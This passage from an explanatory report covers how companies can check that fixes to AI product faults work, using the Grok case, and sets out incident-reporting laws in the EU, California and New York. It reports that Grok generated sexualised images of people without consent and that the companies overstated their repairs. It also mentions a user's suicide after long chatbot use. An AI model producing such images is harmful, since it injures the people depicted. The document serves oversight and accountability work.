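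### Checking that a repair works

The first check is to repeat the reported cases. xAI and X did this with Offlimits' requests and told the court that the chatbot inside X now refused them. The judge found this insufficient. Refusing the same words in one product is weak evidence of how the system handles other wordings, the standalone app or videos. The companies had also not tested requests that mentioned a child's age, because such requests are illegal, so they had little basis for calling those images impossible to make. A company in this position could test indirectly, for example by checking that its age classifier recognises ordinary photographs of children.

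Testers therefore need to make many attempts, varying the wording, the route and the person in the picture. If none of n independent attempts produces the fault, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. The rate could be 10% after 30 clean attempts, or 1% after 300, which would mean 10,000 failures a day in a system that handles a million requests a day.

Engineers should then add these cases to the tests that every new version must pass, so that a later update doesn't bring the fault back. As with tests for flattery, they should keep some variations of the cases out of training and away from whoever designs the filter.

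They also need to keep tracking the signal that first revealed the problem, and divide it by the amount of use. Suppose complaints about a feature fall from 200 a day to 100 after a repair, but its users fall from a million to 400,000 because many have given up on it. The rate has risen from 2 to 2.5 complaints per 10,000 users, so the repair may have failed. X told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The Office objected that nobody knew the original total. The paywall had also greatly reduced the number of images, so even if violations halved, a larger share of the images may have broken the rules.

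Complaints can also stop because victims no longer see the harm. Anyone could find the images that @Grok posted publicly, but a woman whose colleague makes one in the private app may never learn of it. By 6 March, X had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada, but xAI said it had no reliable way to count such images in its standalone product. Without retests or a random sample, xAI could not tell whether its fix had worked or people were making the images privately instead.

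### Who decides

Rao and colleagues list "who monitors?" among the open questions in the field. Grok shows what can happen when the answer is unclear. xAI's assessment of privacy risks did not examine the @Grok account separately, because the company considered it just another way to reach existing services. Yet only that account published every image automatically. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) makes a similar criticism of X's three annual risk reports to the EU, none of which assessed Grok. Vergnolle also cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

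A sensible arrangement lets one engineer on duty switch a feature off without asking anyone, but requires evidence before anyone switches it back on. Someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the feature's popularity should judge that evidence. Safety staff may switch features off too readily, since critics will blame them for harm but seldom for lost usefulness. The company should therefore review each withdrawal within a day or two and record what users lost. When two companies share a product, they should agree beforehand which of them can stop it.

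### What to tell reporters and affected people

Someone who reports a fault should hear whether the company could reproduce it, what it changed and what remains unsolved, so that they can check the repair themselves. The company should say only what its tests support. In Amsterdam, the judge cited the companies' categorical denials as one reason for attaching a penalty to the bans. A company can reasonably withhold the exact wording that produces a harmful image until the repair is in place, as long as the people affected learn what they need to know.

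People who were harmed need different information from people who complained, and most of those harmed will not have complained. If a tax chatbot missed a deduction for 5,000 people, the company can search its records for returns with the same error, then tell those users how much they may have overpaid and how to amend the return. If it can't identify them, it can write to everyone who used the chatbot while it had the error.

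People who don't use the product are harder to reach. But AI Forensics found that 95% of the posts mentioning @Grok were replies to someone else's post. X could therefore have told many account holders that a user had asked Grok to alter a picture they had posted, and offered to remove the result. Such a message would be distressing, and sometimes the picture would show someone other than the account holder. Without it, though, a victim may not know that the altered picture exists.

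### Legal duties in December 2026

Several laws require companies to tell the authorities about serious failures. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

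| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement | In practice, probably 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the largest general-purpose models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
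| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed most of the EU AI Act's Chapter III duties for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone uses. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter and had an original start date of 2 August 2026. But they apply only to high-risk systems, so a lender is unlikely to have to comply with them in practice until the postponed duties take effect.

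Most of the complaints in the earlier sections would not reach these thresholds. California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", such as a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, or a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. New York amended its law to be close to California's. A chatbot that flatters its users, misses tax deductions or writes worse code than last month falls far short. One user's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot probably falls short too, and so do millions of sexualised images.

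Europe's definition is broader but will apply mainly to uses classed as high-risk. From December 2027, a lender would probably have to report a model that illegally discriminated against applicants, but might not have to report a single refusal based on another person's debt. An ordinary chatbot or image generator is not usually high-risk, but Article 55 already requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay. AI Forensics argues that Grok's reach through X could put it in this category.

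Other laws can apply where incident-reporting rules do not. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, as AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* explains. The EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act require platforms such as X to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. Enforcement has been slow. Vergnolle notes that the European Commission had not decided its case against X by 3 December. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, ran its own tests of X and Grok in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert, but found that xAI itself was outside its powers. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that by 14 October it had narrowed the case to illegal content and made no finding.

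Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue in *Position* that governments should collect and connect data on AI use, incidents and their effects. That would supply the usage figures that the incident databases lack.

Reporting deadlines can also discourage companies from looking for harm. The EU's deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, and California's from when the developer discovers it, so a company that never looks for harm may never have to report any. Article 72 partly addresses this by requiring providers to gather evidence as well as pass it on. In the United States, a developer that samples its conversations every month may report more incidents than a careless competitor, and a regulator who compared only the number of reports would think the developer that samples was more dangerous.
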